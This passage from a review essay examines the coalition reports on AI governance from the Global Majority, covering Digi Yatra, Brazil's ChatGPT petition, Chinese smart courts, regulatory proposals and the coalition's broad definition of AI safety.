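At the policy layer, Parsheera asks how Digi Yatra came about. India's civil aviation ministry announced the project in August 2018, after a technical committee had worked on it for more than a year. The ministry published plenty of information but didn't hold a real debate about whether airports needed the system. The government think tank NITI Aayog invited comments on a paper covering Digi Yatra, but the paper came out in November 2022, only a month before the first three airports launched the system. Amazon Web Services later reported that the system had cut the average time at entry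 gates from 15 seconds to about 5. Parsheera suggests that in an earlier discussion, people might have asked whether saving ten seconds justified collecting biometric data on such a scale.

The technical layer covers who designed the system and how. The main contractor, Dataevolve, won an open challenge, and airports chose their own suppliers through tenders. iSPIRT, a think tank backed by the software industry, said it had been "intimately involved", but official documents didn't explain what it did or who had chosen it. The basis for Amazon's involvement was also unclear. Parsheera argues that governments should be as open about where they get advice as about where they buy software.

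She finds the most serious gap in the operational layer. A non-profit company, the Digi Yatra Foundation, runs the system. Its shareholders are the state airports authority and several airport operators. The government maintained that the foundation is not a public body, so it wasn't covered by India's Right to Information Act, which lets citizens demand information from public authorities. The foundation published a privacy policy and answers to common questions, but very little about failure rates or how it handled complaints.

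The government said that passengers' data stayed on their own phones and that airports deleted their copies 24 hours after departure. The limit in the 2018 policy had been one hour. Parsheera objects that the government or the foundation can change such terms on its own, and that outsiders cannot verify whether airports follow them.

Her evidence comes from published documents, so it can't show how well the cameras work or whether anyone has misused the data. But it is good evidence about openness, and it complicates Weber's claim that people need better-structured information rather than more of it, because basic figures on Digi Yatra were missing.

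Outsiders can sometimes fill such gaps. In another chapter, Juan David Gutiérrez of the Universidad de los Andes and Sarah Muñoz-Cadena present a repository of automated decision-making systems in Colombia's public sector. Parsheera could examine Digi Yatra because the government had publicised it, but many official systems get far less attention, and citizens can't question systems they don't know about.

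### ChatGPT in Brazil and the Kyoto session

In 2023 Belli petitioned Brazil's data protection authority, arguing that ChatGPT did not comply with the country's data protection law. Camila Leite, a Brazilian consumer advocate, said at the Kyoto session that the petition relied on the right to know who controls the data, rights over the personal data, and the right to clear information about the criteria and procedures behind automated answers. By October 2023, she said, the authority had not taken the petition forward, although it was consulting on a "sandbox", a supervised space for testing AI.

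Italy's regulator had acted much faster. Wang and Zhu recount that it banned ChatGPT in March 2023 and lifted the ban in April, after OpenAI gave users more information and introduced age checks. Brazil's authority was stricter with Meta in 2024, ordering it to stop training AI on Brazilian users' data within five days or face daily fines.

Belli complained in Kyoto that laws provide for "adequate" information but regulators don't say what counts as adequate. Some flexibility makes sense because technology changes, but without guidance companies can decide for themselves what the word means. His complaint extends the editors' criticism of vague principles to a law already in force.

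The panel didn't settle whether generative AI can be compatible with data protection. One participant pointed out that the law expects companies to collect data for a specific purpose, which is difficult for a system with no fixed use. Musoni replied that the principles already exist and the hard part is applying them. Gbenga Sesan, who works in civil society, described an article about him that began accurately but then credited him with a master's degree he didn't have. He wanted to know who people could turn to when an AI system makes such a mistake.

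### Soft law or binding duties

Contributors disagree about how much to leave to soft law, meaning guidelines and codes that courts cannot enforce. Weber favours it as a supplement to legislation, because the people affected can help write it and it can apply across borders. Jonathan Mendoza of Mexico's data protection authority proposed in Kyoto that a committee of experts agree on non-binding mechanisms for Latin America. Brown wants the law to require disclosure, and Palladino wants stronger public supervisors.

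Soft law's advantage is speed. Belli told the IGF session that a meaningful international regime for AI could take seven to ten years, and suggested that this might be why some technology executives support one. But guidelines usually lack the sanctions that Weber himself considers part of accountability. In 2021 NITI Aayog published principles under which AI systems should be open to external scrutiny and audit. It later helped select Digi Yatra's contractor, but the project still had all the gaps that Parsheera found.

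The EU and China both started with voluntary ethics guidelines in 2019 and have since added binding rules. Binding rules seem better for systems that people can't easily avoid, provided someone enforces them. Belli's petition relied on rights that were already binding, but it made no progress in its first months.

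## The Global Majority: the 2024 report, AI safety and the reports' reception

The EU's AI Act matters well beyond Europe, because foreign companies have to follow it to sell in the EU and other governments borrow from it. People outside Europe had little part in writing it. The coalition's second volume covers AI and its regulation from their perspective.

### Who belongs to the Global Majority

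In the introduction to *AI from the Global Majority*, Belli and Gaspar stress how varied the countries of the Global Majority are. "Global South" usually means the poorer countries, in contrast to a richer North. "Global Majority" is based on population instead, and its supporters like the reminder that people in these countries outnumber everyone else. The editors use both terms, sometimes in the same paragraph.

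The editors think these countries are linked mainly by their history. Almost all were colonies, and the editors believe some colonial exploitation continues in new forms, including digital colonialism. They call this a starting assumption of the volume, so the chapters may not try to prove it.

China is the hardest case for the term "Global Majority". It was never fully colonized, and it has far more computing power than most of the other countries the term covers. The contributors don't agree on where it belongs. The editors include a chapter on Chinese courts, but Elise Racine, a doctoral candidate at Oxford, lists China with the United States and the EU among the "Global Minority powers" that hold most of the world's AI talent and infrastructure. Brazil is somewhere in between. It is a former colony that can afford a large national AI plan, but it relies heavily on foreign platforms.

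Zeerak Talat of Edinburgh University and Hellina Hailu Nigatu of the University of California, Berkeley, object to the term in their chapter. They compare two Ethiopian women who use YouTube: a migrant domestic worker and a software engineer in the United States. When they search in their own language, both come across videos that break YouTube's rules. Removing the videos would help both, but the domestic worker would still lack the medical advice she was looking for. Talat and Nigatu conclude that the term is "still a binary" and hides differences of class, ethnicity and power.

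They seem right about policy. The term is useful for pointing out who is missing from a negotiation, but it doesn't help much in deciding what those people need, since China and a low-income country with no AI regulator have few needs in common.

### Why imported rules fit badly

The first volume already had two chapters on this theme, by Michael Karanicolas on technical standards and the "Majority World" and by Effoduh on regulation in Africa. Companies can often comply with the EU's AI Act by following technical standards, so the people who write those standards also shape products that companies later sell in countries that had no one on the standards committee.

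Many African governments have few rules of their own to counter this. As of March 2024, nine of the continent's 54 states had an AI policy framework and two had set up institutions for it, according to the second volume's chapter on South Africa. European law, a tempting model for governments in that position, is designed for regulators with money and staff. Chinasa T. Okolo, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, proposes that African countries reform and integrate their data rules, cooperate regionally and put more effort into enforcement.

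Companies' rules can also conflict with local norms. Talat and Nigatu describe how Facebook removed a post of village children swimming naked in a pond, which was normal where they lived, because it broke the platform's policy on child nudity. Richard Ngamita, who founded the disinformation research group Thraets, writes that tools for detecting fake videos can wrongly flag genuine footage from cheap phones as manipulated, but he gives no error rates.

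The gap in military AI is partly a gap in participation. Guangyu Qiao-Franco of Radboud University told the launch session in Riyadh that fewer than 20 developing countries contributed regularly to UN talks on autonomous weapons between 2014 and 2023, according to the session captions in IGF's *Data and AI Governance from the Global Majority* (2024). In their chapter, she and Mahmoud Javadi add that many countries unable to build such weapons want to ban them. China had supported a legal ban, but in 2023 it abstained on a UN General Assembly resolution about the weapons.

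### Who wrote the second volume

The 25 chapters, by 42 authors, are in five parts, which cover national approaches, regional approaches, justice for the Global Majority, social effects and proposed solutions. Judging by their biographies, 22 authors work or study in Europe or the United States, and at least 16 in Global Majority countries. The first volume had a larger share in Global Majority countries, at 21 of 28.

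A researcher's current location is only part of their background. Nigatu earned her first degree in Addis Ababa, and Rodrigo Gameiro of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) grew up in Brazil. Talat and Nigatu acknowledge that people who reach such universities have privileges that most campaigners in their home countries lack.

The IGF version shows signs of haste. The header on its left-hand pages is the title of a different book, on cybersecurity in community networks.

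### Chapters with data: Chinese courts and Indian doctors

Most of the volume is argument based on laws, policy papers and other people's research. One exception is the chapter by Liu Zijing, Liu Shaoyu and Lin Ying, who collected 133 examples of "smart court" projects from 55 Chinese regions between 2017 and 2024. Judges in China's lowest courts closed an average of 274 cases each in 2022, which helps explain why courts want the technology.

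The authors describe four local models:

- Shanghai's 206 System, from 2017, checks the evidence in criminal cases for gaps and contradictions.
- Zhejiang's system, Xiaozhi, summarises disputes, suggests questions for the judge and drafts judgments in simple cases such as loans and traffic accidents.
- Suzhou's system drafts legal documents. It is over 95% accurate on the parties' details and the facts, but its draft judgments are only about 70% complete.
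- Shenzhen's system, from June 2024, supports judges at 28 main steps between filing and closing a case.

The Suzhou figures come from the court that built the system. The authors say that they interviewed judges and used questionnaires, but they report no answers, so the chapter tells us more about what the courts installed than about whether justice improved. The chapter's title refers to large language models, but the authors say that China's judicial AI still consists mainly of expert systems, which people have to build and label by hand.

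They worry that a draft judgment could anchor a judge's thinking, that models invent content and that poorer regions can't afford them. The first phase of Guangzhou's internet court alone needed 15.59 million yuan. The conclusion says language models "can be used as robot judges", but the evidence supports only the more cautious view in the body of the chapter, that AI can't replace legal professionals.

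Amrita Sengupta and Shweta Mohandas of India's Centre for Internet and Society surveyed 150 medical practitioners and interviewed others in depth. Sengupta told the IGF session that nearly 60% named a lack of AI training as a barrier, and 41% thought AI could save time and improve clinical decisions. Doctors also had to spend time preparing data and giving feedback on the models. Private hospitals used AI more than public ones, where the need is greater. The survey is good evidence of what doctors expect and fear, but not of whether patients do better.

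### Brazil's cybersecurity and South Africa's AI policy

In his chapter, Belli asks why Brazil ranks well in cybersecurity but suffers so many attacks. He attributes its rise from 71st to 18th in a UN agency's index in 2020 mainly to the rules it had adopted for separate industries. Implementation was patchy, and the national cybersecurity strategy expired in December 2023 with no replacement ready.

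He distinguishes defensive AI, which might spot malicious software, from offensive AI, which might write convincing scam messages. Attackers can also target an AI system itself by tampering with its inputs or training data so that it makes mistakes.

Belli writes in the chapter that Brazil registered 103 billion cyberattacks in 2023. He also writes that Brazil ranks second worldwide, citing a news report whose headline gives 1,379 attacks a minute, or about 725 million a year. The first figure is roughly 140 times the second, so they must measure different things. Belli blames AI for much of the increase in attacks, but neither figure shows how many involved AI.

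Belli's argument about institutions doesn't depend on these numbers. He again criticises the vague wording of Brazil's AI bill, which would put the data protection authority in charge of coordinating other regulators. Belli calls this a "risky gamble" because the authority can barely manage its existing work. He wants a national cybersecurity agency, a system to coordinate public bodies and a network through which companies, researchers and others can take part.

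Sizwe Snail ka Mtuze, Masego Morige and Mbali Nzimande find South Africa even less prepared. The government published a 53-page discussion document on AI strategy in April 2024 and a shorter policy framework that August. Critics quoted in the chapter said the first document was full of jargon, set impossible 12-month deadlines and ignored the problem of securing enough computing power. The authors prefer the framework, which has 12 components, including skills, infrastructure and human control, but they call the whole process a "scramble". They rely a good deal on lawyers' commentaries, including an article on LinkedIn.

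Later events support their complaint about haste. South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026 and announced its withdrawal the same month because the reference list contained fictitious sources that AI had apparently made up, according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026). ITWeb (2026) reported that the news site News24 had found the fake sources and that a government notice dated 12 June made the withdrawal official.

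### Labour and environmental costs

Talat and Nigatu focus mainly on content moderation, the work of finding and removing harmful posts. They write that in 2020 about 90% of Facebook's users lived outside the United States and Canada, but the company spent 87% of its moderation time on posts in the United States. Platforms have since hired more moderators in Africa, Asia and South America, often through contractors. The work is traumatic and badly paid, and moderators who try to form unions risk losing their jobs.

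Some of these workers also label data to make chatbots safer. ChatGPT works poorly in many African languages and wasn't available in Ethiopia until November 2023, so the workers' own communities may benefit little from it.

Talat and Nigatu reject the idea that these communities must choose between neglect and surveillance. They would rather support the ways people already protect themselves and involve those people in designing AI tools. Their case against current practice is strong, but they don't explain how a platform without the profit motive would pay for moderation in hundreds of languages.

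Jess Reia, Rachel Leach and Anuti Shah of the University of Virginia compare how AI policies in Brazil and the United States treat the environment. Leach told the IGF session that both governments presented AI as a solution to environmental problems and paid too little attention to the damage AI causes. Brazil's AI plan, for example, would fund a supercomputer to predict extreme weather. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, treated the technology as a way to expand clean power.

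The authors want regulators to count "embodied carbon", meaning the emissions from every stage of a product's life, from mining to disposal. They also warn that American companies' data centres can worsen droughts in Latin America. Their comparison shows what the policies leave out but does not measure the damage.

### Two proposals from Riyadh

The IGF Data and AI Governance Coalition lists two ideas from the launch among its key proposals for 2024. Racine's is the reparative algorithmic impact assessment. An ordinary impact assessment asks what harm an AI system might do before anyone uses it. Racine wants developers to repair past injustices as well. She imagines an American company testing a mental health chatbot in rural India, and gives it five tasks:

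1. Study the local history, including harm from similar technology, with help from librarians and archivists.
2. Work out the possible harms with the people affected, pay them for their time and change the chatbot in response.
3. Give communities control over their data, perhaps through a trust that decides how the company may use it.
4. Keep monitoring the chatbot, using measures of success that reflect local values.
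5. Provide redress, such as scholarships, computing power and support for local AI centres.

The second task could catch problems that engineers in California would miss. But Racine doesn't say who would make the company do any of this, or who would speak for a community that disagrees. The redress in her example isn't tied to any particular injury, so it looks more like development aid than compensation. The chatbot in the chapter is hypothetical, so the chapter doesn't test the method.

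Catherine Bielick, a doctor and AI researcher at MIT and Harvard, proposed a global agreement modelled on the Paris climate accord. Rich countries would carry more of the burden and share knowledge. Each country would set priorities for its own people, as it does for climate targets, and submit to regular reviews. Poorer countries would get money to build and evaluate AI tools. A periodic "stocktake" would measure the world's overall progress.

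Bielick's model suits a group as varied as the Global Majority, because Ethiopia and Brazil could choose different goals. But countries choose their own targets under the Paris Agreement and face no penalty for missing them, so it is a poor model for the "nonnegotiables" she wants in areas such as health care. There is also no unit for measuring fair access to responsible AI comparable to tonnes of emissions.

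Bielick said that she and her colleagues shouldn't prescribe what the Global Majority needs, so it is a little awkward that the launch's two best-developed proposals came from Oxford and Massachusetts.

### What the coalition means by AI safety

On 18 July 2025 the coalition held a one-day event in Rio called "AI Safety from the Global Majority". The organisers wanted to challenge "Western-centric assumptions" about safety, according to FGV's *AI Safety from the Global Majority*. The programme included the head of Brazil's data protection authority on regulation, Bielick on medicine, and a panel on systemic risk. It also included workshops on Meta's Llama models and on what safety means at iFood and the online marketplace Mercado Livre.

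Many AI researchers use "safety" to mean preventing a system from pursuing goals its developers didn't intend (misalignment) or becoming impossible for people to correct or stop (loss of control). Neither the Rio programme nor the introduction to the 2024 volume mentions these dangers. The editors write about surveillance, discrimination, lost jobs, poor performance in local languages and pollution. Belli's chapter adds cyberattacks and deepfakes. Qiao-Franco and Javadi discuss human control over weapons, but they are concerned with how governments will use AI rather than with AI escaping its operators.

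Others define safety similarly. Okolo launched a project on AI safety and the Global Majority in February 2025, and told a Brookings webinar (2025) that the field often favours Western perspectives and technical risks over broader social harms. She also wrote for the coalition's volume, so her agreement isn't independent support. A separate Global South AI Safety Research Network has projects on multilingual testing, gender, procurement, evaluation methods and health information, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*.

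Independent evidence supports treating language as a safety problem. According to Future Ethics, a preliminary report from the UN's scientific panel on AI found that AI performs less well and less safely in many languages with little training data. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, AI had translated "smallpox" as "syphilis" and confused "antibiotics" with "insecticide", mistakes that could kill someone even if the AI had no misaligned goals.

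The broader definition is justified, but leaving out loss of control is a real gap. People in Nairobi or La Paz would suffer from it too, and they have even less influence than people in San Francisco over the companies building the most powerful systems.

The coalition's next report could fill the gap. Its call for papers on "AI Safety and Security" stayed open until 15 May 2026, according to Belli's email in De Silva-Mitchell. The report doesn't seem to have appeared yet. The coalition launched both earlier volumes at the IGF, so the most likely occasion for the launch is this year's forum in Nairobi. The forum runs from 14 to 18 December, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Internet Governance Forum Secretariat Issues Call for Session Proposals for 2026 IGF* (2026).

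### How people have received the reports

The Riyadh launch left little time for criticism. The IGF session page lists 21 speakers for a 90-minute session, with ten minutes for feedback. Participants agreed that the subject "is key and must be further explored". They also promised a shorter report in 2025 connecting AI sovereignty with the Global Majority, but the coalition's activity report for that year doesn't list one.

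Stefanie Efstathiou, who spoke for the youth committee of EURid, the registry for .eu internet addresses, praised the book's regional approaches and asked for young people to have a larger role. She agreed with Bielick that countries need some minimum common understanding. A EURid manager had helped organise the session. Digital Watch's *DC-DNSI* (2024), an outside summary mistakenly given another session's title, describes the discussion but does not review the book. It lists questions the speakers left open, such as who is liable when AI contributes to a wrong diagnosis.

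It helps to separate three kinds of reception:

- Listing means that someone has made a book available. The digital library of the state court in Ceará, Brazil, has a copy of *AI from the Global Majority*, for example, which doesn't show that any judge has read it.
- Citation means that another author refers to a book. The second volume cites the first, but Belli and Gaspar edited both.
- Influence means that someone acted differently because of a book, which is much harder to establish.

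The coalition's activity reports for 2024 and 2025 mention no independent academic review of the volumes and no government or UN body that used them. The activity reports are only a few pages long, so this is weak evidence that no such review or use exists. The Springer editions also came out only in 2026, and academic reviews are often slow to appear.

The phrase "Global Majority" has spread more widely than the books. A Brussels workshop held in July 2025 for the United Nations University's fiftieth anniversary used it, according to Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *Learning from the Global Majority* (2026). Four of the second volume's authors belong to the research group that led the workshop. This is a personal link between the workshop and the books, but the term was already in wide use.

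The book may influence a government most directly through Belli himself. He sits on the Brazilian committee responsible for proposing a new cybersecurity strategy and agency, the subjects of his chapter. If Brazil adopts his ideas, it will be hard to tell whether the book influenced the decision or only his membership of the committee did.

The reports could also reach governments through the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN invited submissions before the first session, which it scheduled for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva, according to IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Dialogue covers many of the coalition's concerns, but many other organisations share them, so the overlap doesn't show that delegates used the reports. Better evidence would be a government citing a chapter in its submission, or adopting a proposal it could have found only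 in that chapter.
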